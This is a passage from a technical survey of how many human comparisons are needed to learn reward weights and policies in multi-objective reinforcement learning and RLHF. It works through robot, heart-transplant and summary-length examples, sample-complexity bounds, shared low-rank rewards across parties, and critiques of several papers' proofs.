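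Other mixed methods try to learn how the AI annotator is biased. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) estimates the human reward and the annotator's bias together. This is difficult because either one can explain the same answer. If an annotator tends to favor longer responses and the better response is also the longer one, we learn little about quality from its choice. Pairs in which the better response is shorter separate the two explanations. A good rule for selecting pairs therefore has to count only the information about human preferences that remains after allowing for bias.

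*DIAL* (2026) corrects position bias in a panel of AI annotators, then adjusts their consensus using a few human comparisons. With so few human labels, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them alone often has no finite solution, because the best-fitting score for an option that has won all its comparisons is infinite. The AI labels supply the missing information. If AI labels are also scarce, a second version of the method lets the human comparisons change the consensus more.

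The choice of which pairs to send to people can take the cost of labeling into account. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), each pair has its own cost and its own probability of going to a person, and expensive pairs are less likely to be chosen. An AI annotator's predictions help set those probabilities. The method is meant for comparing language models, but the same way of weighing costs would suit a project in which one objective needs an expert and another does not.

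*CrowdAgent* (2025) uses people only for the ambiguous cases in a task about whether one statement follows from another, but most of the money still went to them. An AI model's first pass over 4,000 items cost $0.38 and was 79% accurate. Human batches, which cost about $3 each, helped raise accuracy to 89%.

Another way to get more from a few human labels is to train a small classifier on a language model's internal activations and let it label the remaining pairs. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared this with training on 50,000 original labels in a small human evaluation. The classifier's labels did better with IPO, a variant of DPO, but worse with DPO itself, which was the most sensitive to label noise. A full evaluation would have needed about 20,000 human judgements, more than the researchers could afford.

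## When the objectives are known and only the weights must be asked for

People have to answer the fewest questions when the designer can already measure every objective. A delivery robot records its own speed and energy use, so nobody needs to watch clips to judge them. The designer needs comparisons only to learn how much weight a person gives each objective. For the robot this is a single number, the weight on speed, because the weights on speed and energy saving sum to one.

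As before, F is best above a speed weight of 0.625, S below 0.375, and M in between. If the person never makes mistakes, two questions are enough:

1. F or M? If the answer is F, the robot should run F, and no second question is needed.
2. M or S? The answer is the policy to run.

A person who picks M both times could have a speed weight of 0.4 or 0.6. The designer doesn't need to know which until a new policy becomes available.

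### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the true weight is 0.6 and the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. M then scores 7 and F scores 6.8, so the person picks M only 55% of the time. This probability exceeds one half by 0.0498, which equals two standard errors after about 400 answers, by the same calculation as for the summary lengths.

At nine seconds per answer, 400 answers take an hour. The questions would also have to cover different trips with the same scores, since a person asked the same question 400 times would just remember their last answer. This effort prevents a loss of only 0.2, about 3% of M's score. With 25 answers, the majority favours the wrong policy about 31% of the time, for an average loss of 0.06.

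Ruling out S takes far fewer answers. M beats S by 1.8, so the person picks M 86% of the time, and about eight answers are enough. In general, a small gap $g$ shifts the share of answers by about $g/4$, so detecting it takes about $16/g^2$ answers, while missing it means a loss of only $g$. A designer who can accept a loss of 0.5 needs about 64 answers for a pair, because larger gaps will have shown up by then and smaller ones are within the accepted loss.

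Estimating the weight itself to within 0.01 from comparisons of F and M takes about 2,500 answers, again at two standard errors. Choosing a good policy can therefore take far fewer answers than learning the weights. *The Minimax Complexity of Preference-Based Decision Making in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* claims a similar general result, that the difficulty of selecting a policy depends on the shape of the Pareto front and that selecting one does not require recovering the rewards.

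The designer can also learn about F and M by asking about F and S. The reward gap between F and S changes twice as fast with the speed weight, so about 180 answers show that the weight is below 0.625. But this only works if the designer knows how consistent the person is. If F wins 83% of the time against S, the weight could be 0.6, or it could be 0.65 for a noisier person whose reward gaps count for a third less. The best policy is M in the first case and F in the second. Comparing F with M avoids this problem, because the better policy gets the majority however noisy the answers are.

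### Comparing whole policies

With more objectives, the designer needs a systematic way to find the weights. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives one for $k$ objectives. It assumes that the designer knows how the environment works and can compute the best policy for any weights. The person compares whole policies, always gives the same answer to the same question, and says "indistinguishable" when the two policies' scores differ by no more than a threshold $\epsilon$.

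1. The designer computes the best policy for each objective alone, and the person picks a favourite in $k-1$ comparisons. For the robot these policies are F and S, and somebody with a speed weight of 0.6 picks F, by 6.8 to 5.2.
2. The designer computes more policies whose returns point in new directions. For the robot, S is the only one needed. This step requires no questions.
3. A plain comparison shows that S is worse than F but not by how much. The person therefore compares S with a diluted version of F, in which the robot runs F with probability $p$ and otherwise stays in its dock, scoring zero on both objectives. The designer adjusts $p$ by bisection, halving the remaining range each time, until the person can't tell the two apart.
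4. The resulting ratios give a set of linear equations for the weights, and the designer computes the best policy for those weights.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the search for $p$ runs between 0 and 1. The person prefers S when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.75, prefers the diluted F at 0.875, 0.813 and 0.781, and finds them indistinguishable at 0.766. S is therefore worth about 0.766 times as much as F. With speed weight $w$, S scores $10 - 8w$ and F scores $2 + 8w$, so

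$$10 - 8w = 0.766\,(2 + 8w)$$

and $w$ is 0.60 to two decimal places. This took seven questions, including the one that chose F over S.

The number of questions grows as $k \log(k/\epsilon)$, so doubling the number of objectives slightly more than doubles the questions. There is at most one search for each objective after the first, and halving the threshold adds about one question to each search. When several people want their own policies, the designer can reuse most of the computation but has to question each person separately.

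The guarantee on the final policy is weaker than one might expect from the number of questions. Shao and colleagues prove that the policy's loss is at most of order $k^{13/6}\epsilon^{1/3}$, where $\epsilon$ describes how finely the person can discriminate, so the designer cannot choose it. Because of the cube root, the bound is only 10 times smaller for a person who notices differences 1,000 times smaller. Nobody knows whether the cube root is necessary.

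Shao and colleagues also bound the error in the policies' scores directly, so their proof does not require accurate weights. Suppose a third objective, noise, hardly differs between the available policies. The person's answers then provide little information about its weight, and the estimate may be far off. But no policy can gain or lose much on noise, so the error does little harm.

People can't easily compare policies written as long lists of states and actions. Nor can they judge a policy well from a single trip, because they can't tell whether the policy alternates between good and bad trips or is always mediocre. Shao and colleagues replace each policy with at most $k+1$ trajectories and their probabilities, chosen to keep the average return exactly the same. A commuter might compare a road that takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise with a subway that always takes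 an hour. A small random sample of trips would be simpler, but it would usually leave out rare events such as crashes, which may matter most to the person.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked real people for their weights on six outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts. The outcomes were years of life gained, survival on the waiting list, the transplant rate, the transplant rates of two disadvantaged groups, and how far hearts travel. Participants compared two hypothetical sets of results for the whole system. One set might have fewer deaths on the waiting list but fewer transplants for patients from poor communities.

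The method starts with all possible weights and discards those that contradict an answer. Each early question cuts through the middle of those that remain, as in bisection, but with six weights instead of one. A second phase works through a long list of candidate weights and guarantees a given accuracy if the answers are correct.

The 26 participants who finished answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. The results exclude people who gave up, on average after 8.3 questions. In simulations with six objectives, the method needed about as many questions as the participants who finished, while randomly chosen questions did not reach the target accuracy within 250.

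No method can do much better when answers are exact. For $d$ objectives, there are roughly $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$ sets of weights that differ by more than $\epsilon$. Each question has only three possible answers, including a tie, so at best it cuts the number of candidates to a third. Zilberstein and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that any method needs at least about $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ questions.

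They then trained an allocation policy on the participants' average weights and tested it in a simulation based on records from 2019. It achieved 95% of the score possible with perfect knowledge of future patients and donors, against 66% for the current US policy. But a simple rule that always chose the patient with the most years of life to gain reached 92% without using any weights. Participants gave life years the largest weight, so knowing which objective mattered most was enough to get most of the improvement over the current policy.

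These scores all use the average weights, but participants' individual weights differed. The weight on life years averaged 0.37 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the average weights may suit some participants much less well.

### Why noise makes precision expensive

Bisection needs few answers because each exact answer rules out half of the remaining range. A noisy answer only makes one half more likely to contain the weight. The table shows how many answers it takes to find the robot owner's speed weight. The first method places each question at the middle of the remaining range, using mixtures of policies where necessary. The second repeatedly compares F with S, assuming a true weight of 0.6 and a known level of noise, and takes the error to be two standard errors.

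| Error in the speed weight | Exact answers, bisection | Noisy answers, F against S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 1,100 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 112,000 |

Making the estimate ten times more precise adds about three questions in the first case and multiplies the number by 100 in the second, where answers are noisy. Choosing better pairs to compare would reduce the number of questions in the noisy case, but it would still grow with the square of the precision, because answers are nearly random close to the person's point of indifference and predictable far from it.

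In simulations by Zilberstein and colleagues, a method that runs a binary search on each objective needed about as few questions as theirs when answers were exact, but its error grew most when they added noise. Their own method had 30% less error. The noise was mild because it shifted the comparison by a limited amount and could never reverse a clear preference, whereas a Bradley–Terry annotator occasionally gets even an easy question wrong.

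### Checking a bound for noisy answers

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim that $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, up to constants and a factor for the confidence level, are enough to learn the weights on $d$ objectives to within $\epsilon$. They describe their method as recovering hidden rewards, but the reward for each objective is one of its inputs, so only the weights are unknown. Their main assumptions are:

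- the person applies one fixed set of weights and answers according to the Bradley–Terry model
- no two behaviours differ by more than a fixed amount
- the differences between behaviours cover every objective
- the designer knows how the environment works

The proof treats the problem as logistic regression. The inputs are the differences in return between the two behaviours, the outputs are the labels, and the coefficients are the weights. With $N$ labels, the average loss on the data differs from the expected loss by at most about $\sqrt{d/N}$ for every set of weights. The weights that fit the data best therefore have nearly the lowest expected loss. Since the expected loss is curved around the true weights, a small excess loss means a small error in the weights.

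One step in this argument does not support the claimed number of labels. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the weights, so limiting that error to $\epsilon$ requires controlling the loss to within about $\epsilon^2$. By the paper's bound, that takes $d/(\epsilon^2)^2 = d/\epsilon^4$ labels. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 would require 10,000 labels per objective instead of 100.

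The rate $d/\epsilon^2$ may still be right. Standard theory for logistic regression gives the same dependence on $\epsilon$, and the robot's figures match it, since cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many labels. But the comparisons have to vary enough on every objective, not just include it. If only one pair in a hundred differs in energy use, learning the weight on energy takes roughly a hundred times as many labels.

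Cherukuri and Lala also claim that every method needs at least about $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. In their proof, they imagine two people, one who cares only about the first objective and another who also gives the second objective a small weight, $\sin\epsilon$. They then calculate the number of labels as though that weight were zero. This matters because the comparison between the first two objectives best distinguishes the two people. With the weight restored, the argument works for randomly drawn pairs when $\epsilon$ is small. But a method that chooses its own pairs could repeatedly compare those two objectives and tell the people apart with only about $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, so the claim about every method remains unproved.

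Cherukuri and Lala's claim that $d/\epsilon^2$ labels recover the whole Pareto front has less support. A designer who knows the rewards and the environment can compute the front without any labels, because it does not depend on anyone's preferences. Labels from one person only show which part of the front that person prefers. To cover the front, they combine estimates for about $(1/\epsilon)^{d-1}$ sets of weights, or 10,000 for five objectives and an error of 0.1. If these sets belong to different people, each person has to provide labels, and the bound does not count those labels. If they all come from one person, the estimates converge on the same weights and do not spread along the front.

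The experiments, which use simulated labels, are inconclusive. The first involves a thermostat with three temperatures that balances energy efficiency against comfort. With true weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the estimates averaged 0.232 and 0.768. Over ten runs, the method's total error in the weights was 0.136, almost the same as the 0.139 for ordinary logistic regression. In a further test, reducing the number of comparisons left the average error unchanged at 0.259, so the results do not show how accuracy improves with more labels.

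### Environment samples for every weighting

Both methods assume that the designer already knows how the environment works. Otherwise the robot has to find out by acting, and the designer would like to collect this data once and use it for any weights that people ask for later. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2021), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, showed that, leaving out logarithmic factors, this takes at most about

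$$\frac{\min\{d, S\}\, H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2}$$

runs, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in a run and $\epsilon$ the acceptable loss. With many states, ten objectives could therefore require ten times as much data as one.

Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, finds a much slower increase for a learner with a simulator that it can start from any state and action. For $m$ objectives, the necessary number of simulated steps is about

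$$\frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2}\,\min\{S, \log(em)\}$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and $H$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, a measure of how far ahead rewards matter. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors in everything except $m$. $\log(em)$ is 1 for one objective, 3.3 for ten and 5.6 for a hundred. Wang counts single steps and Wu and colleagues count whole runs, so we can't compare the two totals directly, but we can compare how they grow with the number of objectives.

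The growth is logarithmic because similar weightings can share data. Any weighted mix of the $m$ rewards is close to a plain average of a few of them, allowing repeats, and how many are needed depends on the desired accuracy and hardly on $m$. If each average uses $q$ rewards, there are at most $m^q$ averages. The data needed to get all of them right at once grows with the logarithm of their number, $q\log m$. A direct version of this argument would still need too much data at high accuracy, so Wang builds up each policy's value through successively finer approximations.

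With about $S$ times as much data as one reward requires, where $S$ is the number of states, the learner knows the environment well enough to plan for any reward, so further objectives require no more data. Wang also proves that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues had called their own bound nearly optimal, but Wang points out that a lemma behind their lower bound fails as stated.

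None of this limits the number of labels people must give. Wang's learner is given every objective's reward and each person's weights as a list of numbers, so nobody has to compare anything. Suppose 1,000 people want policies for six objectives. The learner needs about 2.8 times as much simulator data as for one objective, and the designer collects it only once. If finding each person's weights takes 40 questions, as in the transplant study, people must answer 40,000 in total. The two requirements are separate, except that the final policy's loss reflects errors in both the weights and the model of the environment.

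### When people do not have fixed weights

The low question counts depend on a person judging policies by a weighted sum with one set of weights. Someone who insists on an energy score of at least 6 and otherwise wants the fastest robot prefers M to F and M to S, as does a person with a speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. If a better motor made a policy with scores of (10, 5.5) possible, it would score higher than M under every weight in that range, but the person who insists on at least 6 for energy would reject it.

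Allowing for every such rule would require too much communication. Zilberstein and colleagues consider two people who can have any preferences, provided that a higher score on an objective never makes an outcome worse. Even finding the outcome with the highest combined value for them can take communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. A designer who suspects a minimum requirement would do better to ask about it directly.

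Using diluted policies also assumes that a person values a 50% chance of a trip at half the value of the trip. Suppose the robot's owner dislikes risk and treats a probability $p$ as if it were $p^2$. They would then find S and the diluted F equally good at a probability of 0.87 instead of 0.76, and the designer would estimate a speed weight of 0.55 instead of 0.6. M would still be the best policy, but a similar error near one of the boundaries would change the choice.

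Weights may also change with the situation. If speed has a weight of 0.7 on workdays and 0.5 at weekends, the average over equal numbers of workday and weekend questions is 0.6, which favours M, although F would have been better by 0.6 on workdays. The designer could ask about workdays and weekends separately, but this would take twice as many questions. Changes during questioning are harder to handle, especially for bisection. If somebody's speed weight is 0.45 at the first question and 0.6 from then on, bisection rules out everything above 0.5 after the first answer and never returns to it.

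In the transplant study, participants answered ten more random questions after their weights had been estimated. The estimates predicted 75.8% of the answers exactly, or 80.0% without the ones that participants called "too close to call". Counting near misses of up to 0.1 in the predicted score as correct raises the figure for all answers to 91.2%. Each question appeared only once, so we cannot tell whether the wrong predictions came from careless answers or from preferences that do not fit a weighted sum. Three language models, given the participants' earlier answers and written explanations, did no better than the weighted sum. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language-model method 79.2%. These results give some support for linear weights, though Zilberstein and colleagues did not test a specific alternative such as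 minimum requirements.

Many people could not state their weights as numbers, and comparisons are useful because they don't require it. Having no settled view of how much energy a faster trip is worth is a different problem. Drago and colleagues point out that theories of rational choice can do without the assumption that a person can rank every pair. Bisection needs that assumption, because it treats "I can't tell" as a statement that two options are equally good. If the robot's owner gives that answer to the first diluted comparison, at $p = 0.5$, the search stops and the equations give a speed weight of 0.75. The robot then runs F, although its owner has expressed no such preference.

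## How many comparisons one compromise policy needs

The delivery robot can measure its own speed and energy use, but no instrument measures how considerately it drives around pedestrians or how helpful a chatbot's answer is. The designer has to learn the rewards themselves for objectives like these from people's comparisons. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated each person's reward is and how much different people's rewards have in common.

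### One person's reward

Training a policy can take millions of environment samples, far more than anybody could judge. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, proved that the number of questions need not grow with the number of samples. They place an interface between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps track of every reward function that still fits the answers, along with one fixed reference trajectory. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, the interface works as follows:

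1. It checks whether the remaining reward functions roughly agree on how much better or worse the new trajectory is than the reference.
2. If they agree, it returns that value without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, it has the person compare the two trajectories many times and converts the share of answers into a reward gap.
4. It then discards the reward functions that do not fit the measured gaps.

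Disagreements soon become rare. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, then once the person has judged about ten sufficiently different trajectories, the features of any new one are a combination of features already judged. The eluder dimension $d_R$ measures roughly how many times a new trajectory can still surprise the learner. For a weighted sum of $d$ features it is about $d$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most about

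$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $g$ is the largest error in the rewards with which the algorithm can still find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best. $\alpha$ is the slope of the curve relating reward gaps to answers, measured where the curve is flattest.

For the result to hold, the true reward must be among the functions that the interface considers, the designer must know the curve, the curve's slope must never fall below $\alpha$, and the algorithm must tolerate small errors in the rewards. The proof also assumes, unrealistically, that a person's repeated answers to the same question are independent. For ten features, an accuracy of 0.1 and reward gaps of at most 1, the person must answer each question roughly 26,000 times, ignoring constants and a logarithm.

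The smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, $\alpha$, is 0.197 for gaps of up to 1, 0.0066 for gaps of up to 5, and 0.000045 for gaps of up to 10. Since the bound contains $1/\alpha^2$, widening the range from 1 to 10 multiplies the bound by about 19 million. People answer almost identically for gaps of 9 and 10, so telling these gaps apart takes very many answers.

Yet Wang and colleagues show that even error-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose one route always gives the robot a middling trip, and another gives a good trip or a bad one with equal probability. Error-free comparisons between single trips reveal only their order. If a good trip is worth 10 and a bad one 0, the second route averages 5, so the first route is better if a middling trip is worth 7 and worse if it is worth 3. The order of the trips is the same in both cases. Occasional mistakes reveal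 the size of the gaps in value, because people make fewer mistakes when the gap is large. The method of Shao and colleagues did not need mistakes because it asked people to compare random mixtures of policies.

The number of questions need not grow with the number of samples, but it may still be larger. For a task with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, Wang and colleagues give bounds of about $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $H^2S^2A^2/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ questions, where each question compares two single steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound on questions is about 100 times the bound on episodes. The result shows that an environment being hard to explore does not by itself increase the number of questions needed.

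Learning a reward function that is right everywhere, including in situations that a good policy never meets, is harder. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies how many questions it takes to find a reward that reproduces all of an annotator's answers. Even if the annotator never makes mistakes, a designer who fixes the questions in advance may need $HSA(SA-1)/2$ of them, which is 7,800 in the same small task. Choosing each question based on earlier answers lowers this to the order of $HSA\log_2(SA)$, or about 2,100, because the problem then resembles sorting a list at every step. With fewer questions, the error in the recovered reward can be arbitrarily large.

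### Several parties with related rewards

If every party needs this many labels, the total grows in proportion to the number of parties. Zhong and colleagues show when the parties can share the work. They start from a fixed set of labels, each marked with the party that gave it, and assume that party $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R_i(x,y) = \theta_i^\top \phi(x,y) + C_0$$

The vector $\phi$ lists $d$ known features, such as the numbers that a pretrained language model computes internally for a text. The vector $\theta_i$ contains the party's weights on those features, and $C_0$ is the shared constant that keeps rewards positive.

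The crucial assumption is that the weights are related:

$$\theta_i = U z_i$$

All parties share the matrix $U$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and each party has its own $z_i$, which contains $r$ numbers. The number $r$ is called the rank. Suppose the text has 1,000 features, but people's tastes vary in only three ways, which might correspond to helpfulness, caution and length. $U$ describes how each of the three depends on the features, and parties differ only in how they weigh the three. The learner isn't told what the three are. For 1,000 parties, learning each party's weights separately means estimating a million numbers, while sharing $U$ means estimating about 6,000.

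The method has three steps:

1. Fit $U$ and every $z_i$ together by making all the parties' labels as probable as possible.
2. Around each party's estimated weights, draw a confidence set containing all the weights that remain plausible.
3. Score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable weights in those sets, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The last step is called pessimism. If one policy's welfare is estimated at 7 but could plausibly be as low as 4, and another's is estimated at 6 but could plausibly be as low as 5.5, the method chooses the second. Without this step, it would tend to choose policies that look good only because their estimates are based on few labels.

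### The two bounds

The first bound concerns the rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every party's estimate satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_i - \theta_i\|_{\Sigma_i} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{k} + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)}$$

where

- $n$ is the number of labels from each party
- $k$ is the number of parties
- $d$ is the number of features and $r$ the rank
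- $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails
- $\Sigma_i$ is a matrix that records how much party $i$'s pairs differ in each feature
- $\lesssim$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the pairs that party $i$ labelled. On the right, the term with $d$ is part of the error from estimating the shared matrix, and it falls as more parties contribute. The $r^2$ does not fall, because each party's position on the $r$ shared dimensions has to be learned from its own labels, however many other parties there are. The last term, which makes the guarantee hold for all parties at once, grows very slowly.

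The second bound concerns the policy. If $J$ is the chosen welfare function, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the one the method returns, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2\log d}{k} + \log\frac{k}{\delta}\right)}$$

$$C^* = \max_i \big\|\Sigma_i^{-1/2}\, \mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))\big]\big\|$$

The coefficient $C^*$ measures how well each party's labels cover what the best policy does. If the best policy relies on a feature that varies in only one comparison out of 100, $C^*$ can be ten times larger, and reaching the same loss then takes 100 times as many labels. Because of pessimism, the labels need to cover only the best policy, not bad ones. But $C^*$ is a maximum over parties, so one poorly covered party weakens the guarantee for everyone. A party with few labels does too, because Zhong and colleagues set $n$ to the smallest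 number of labels from any party.

Halving the loss takes four times as many labels, as it did when only the weights were unknown. Zhong and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$. With very many parties, their method comes within a factor of about $\sqrt r$ of this limit, ignoring the logarithmic term. Their proof of the limit uses a case in which every party has the same reward and the same set of labels. It therefore shows how hard it is to learn one reward from $n$ labels, but not how much conflict between parties adds to the difficulty.

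The theory also covers tasks with many steps, but only if the designer already knows how the environment responds to actions. It does not include the number of environment samples needed to learn those responses, so combining it with the one-party result does not give a single bound for a robot that must learn both the responses and people's preferences.

### Shared against separate learning

Suppose there are 1,000 features, the rank is 3 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The number of labels each party needs for a given accuracy is proportional to the quantity in the large brackets. For separate learning, Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier bound that has $d$ in place of the first two terms.

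| Parties | Brackets, shared | Brackets, separate | Shared labels as a share of separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,231 | 1,005 | 620% |
| 100 | 638 | 1,008 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 81 | 1,010 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 27 | 1,012 | 2.7% |

With 1,000 parties, shared learning can match the accuracy of separate learning with about one twelfth of the labels. If separate learning used 100,000 labels from each party, shared learning would need about 8,000 from each. With ten parties, the bound for shared learning is six times worse than the bound for separate learning. The two methods break even at a little above $r^2\log d$ parties, which is about 62 here.

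Shared learning is probably not actually worse than separate learning with ten parties. It has only about 3,000 numbers to estimate, against 10,000 for separate learning, and its bound is larger than this count suggests because of an extra factor of $r$ and a logarithm. A simulation by Zhong and colleagues supports this. With 24 parties, 24 features and rank 3, the brackets come to 44 for shared learning and 30 for separate learning, yet shared learning lost less welfare at every number of labels they tried, from 150 to 3,000 per party.

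In the same simulation, the parties form three clusters, each with its own favourite action, and a fourth action is a compromise. Pooling had a substantial loss however many labels it used, whether it weighted every label equally or every party equally, so the loss does not come only from some parties answering more questions than others. Programs that satisfy all the theory's assumptions generated the labels, and the paper reports no comparable test with people.

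Two of those assumptions limit where the table applies. One is that $n$ must be much larger than $d + \log(k/\delta)$, so every party must give well over 1,000 labels, even where the brackets contain 81. Shared learning should therefore be much more accurate when each party gives many labels, but the theorem does not cover a party that gives only 100. Four teachers who each answer 3,900 questions might meet this condition with a few hundred features, but most crowdworkers would not answer enough questions individually and would have to be grouped into larger parties.

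The parties' preferences must also be varied enough, in a balanced way. Suppose 999 parties care only about speed and one cares only about noise. The theorem's measure of balance, the condition number, is then 999, and the theorem requires it to stay below a fixed constant. Balance matters because the learner can use only that one party's labels to learn how noise depends on the 1,000 features. Sharing helps with tastes that many parties hold in different proportions, but does little for a taste that only one party holds.

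### Why three welfare functions have the same rate

The bound on the policy has the same form whether the designer maximizes the average, the product or the minimum of the parties' rewards. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the choice of rule mainly affects the social outcome and not how hard the rewards are to learn. Their proof depends on how errors in the parties' rewards carry over into each rule. If $e_i$ is the error in a policy's value to party $i$, the error in welfare is at most

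- for the average, the mean of the $|e_i|$
- for the minimum, the largest $|e_i|$
- for the product, the mean of the $|e_i|$ times the ratio of the highest value any party can get to the lowest

The first bound limits every party's error, so the errors in all three expressions shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of labels. But the constants can be very different. Suppose a policy is worth 9 to one party and 1 to another, and the estimate of the second value is wrong by a small amount $e$. The average is then wrong by $0.5e$, the minimum by $e$ and the geometric mean by $1.5e$. For the same error in welfare, the minimum therefore needs about four times as many labels as the average, and the geometric mean about nine times as many.

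Raising the constant $C_0$ reduces this sensitivity. If both parties' values are 10 higher, an error of $e$ shifts the geometric mean by only about $0.66e$. But a large constant also makes the product behave like the average, as the earlier examples showed. The product reacts strongly to small changes in low rewards, which is why it protects the worse-off party and also why learning it takes many comparisons.

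The average could have a better bound than the theorem gives. An intermediate result in the proof limits the parties' mean squared error to about $(r + rd\log d/k)/n$, without the extra factor of $r$. With 1,000 parties in the table's example, this gives 24 instead of 81. The three rules share a rate partly because the method uses the same confidence sets for all of them. These sets are wide enough to guarantee accuracy for every party, which a designer who wants only a high average does not need.

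Two further constants affect all three rules. One is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, which enters as $1/\alpha^2$, as in the one-party result. The proof uses the slope at the largest gap that the limits on features and weights allow. That gap is about 9.5 in the simulation, but no party's actual gap between the options it compared exceeds 4.7. The other constant is the smallest amount of variation in any feature direction. If the total size of the features is limited, that variation has to shrink as features are added, so the formula leaves out part of the dependence on $d$.

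Such bounds are better for showing how the number of labels grows than for deciding how many to collect. Zhong and colleagues give one bound with all its constants, for the von Neumann winner, which requires no rewards. With two parties, three responses to a single prompt and $\delta = 0.05$, it takes up to 9 million labels per party to guarantee that no rival wins by more than 55% to 45%. By comparison, measuring each of the three margins to within 0.1, at two standard errors, takes 400 labels per pair, or 1,200 in total.

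### Two answers from the same person

The theory for many parties assumes that every label identifies the party that gave it. Shirali and colleagues study what a designer can achieve with less information. As the earlier examples showed, no method can reliably learn from anonymous labels which response has the highest average reward. A designer can do better knowing only that two labels came from the same person.

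To see why, consider the medium and short summaries again. Types A and C prefer medium by 1 and type B prefers short by 3, so the average gap is −1/3. DPO in effect assumes that the share of people who choose medium is $\sigma(-1/3)$, or 41.7%. The real share is 50.3%. The difference arises because the curve is not a straight line, so the average of the three probabilities is not the probability at the average gap. A standard approximation adds a term for how much the gaps vary:

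$$P(\text{medium} \succ \text{short}) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is a person's reward gap, $\bar\Delta$ its average over people, and $\sigma''$ the curvature of the S-shaped curve. The variance of 1, −3 and 1 is 3.56, and the extra term is 7.1 percentage points. The prediction rises to 48.9%, much closer to the real share.

Two answers per person are enough to estimate the variance. If one randomly chosen person compares the two summaries twice, they choose medium both times with a probability of 35.7%. If two different people each compare them once, both choose medium with a probability of 25.3%. If answers varied only because of noise, the two figures would be equal, so the difference of 10.4 points measures how much people disagree. In practice, nobody has to answer the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues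 use data from people who each labelled two different pairs to train a model that predicts both answers jointly, then apply it to the same pair twice.

This information is easy to collect, because most annotators answer many questions and the designer only has to keep an anonymous identifier. But it only improves the approximation. In the summary example, the corrected formula predicts a share above one half only when the average gap is positive, so a model fitted to the real 50.3% would still rank medium first. In a small synthetic test, Shirali and colleagues found that the correction moved DPO's policy towards the options with the highest average reward, and that strengthening the correction beyond the theoretically recommended level moved the policy further.

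### Labels from every party on every pair

Next, suppose that one member of each party labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a modified DPO learns the policy with the best average reward (again with a KL penalty) if it keeps only the pairs on which all parties agreed.

The reason is a convenient property of the Bradley–Terry model. The odds that party $i$ chooses option 2 over option 1 are $e^{\Delta_i}$. When every party answers independently, the odds that all choose option 2, against all choosing option 1, are the product of the separate odds:

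$$\frac{P(\text{all choose 2})}{P(\text{all choose 1})} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} e^{\Delta_i} = e^{k\bar\Delta}$$

Among unanimous pairs, the log-odds are therefore exactly $k$ times the average gap. For the summaries, all three types choose medium 2.5% of the time and short 6.9% of the time, so short wins 73% of the unanimous answers, which is the right result. About 19 unanimous answers establish this at two standard errors. Only 9.4% of questions produce one, so the designer has to ask all three types about 200 times, which takes 600 labels. With anonymous labels, about 100,000 would establish the wrong result.

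The usable share shrinks quickly as the number of parties grows. The table shows three cases. In the first, every party prefers the same option and chooses it 90% of the time. In the second, all parties are indifferent. In the third, half the parties prefer one option and half prefer the other, and each party chooses its preferred option 90% of the time.

| Parties | Same preference | Indifferent | Opposite preferences |
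|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| 4 | 66% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.2% | 0.0012% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.0002% | 0.000000007% |

With ten parties, one usable pair takes about 29 labels in the first case, 5,100 in the second and 850,000 in the third. Adding parties makes a unanimous answer more informative, because its log-odds are $k$ times the average gap. But this information grows no faster than $k^2$, while the share of unanimous pairs falls exponentially.

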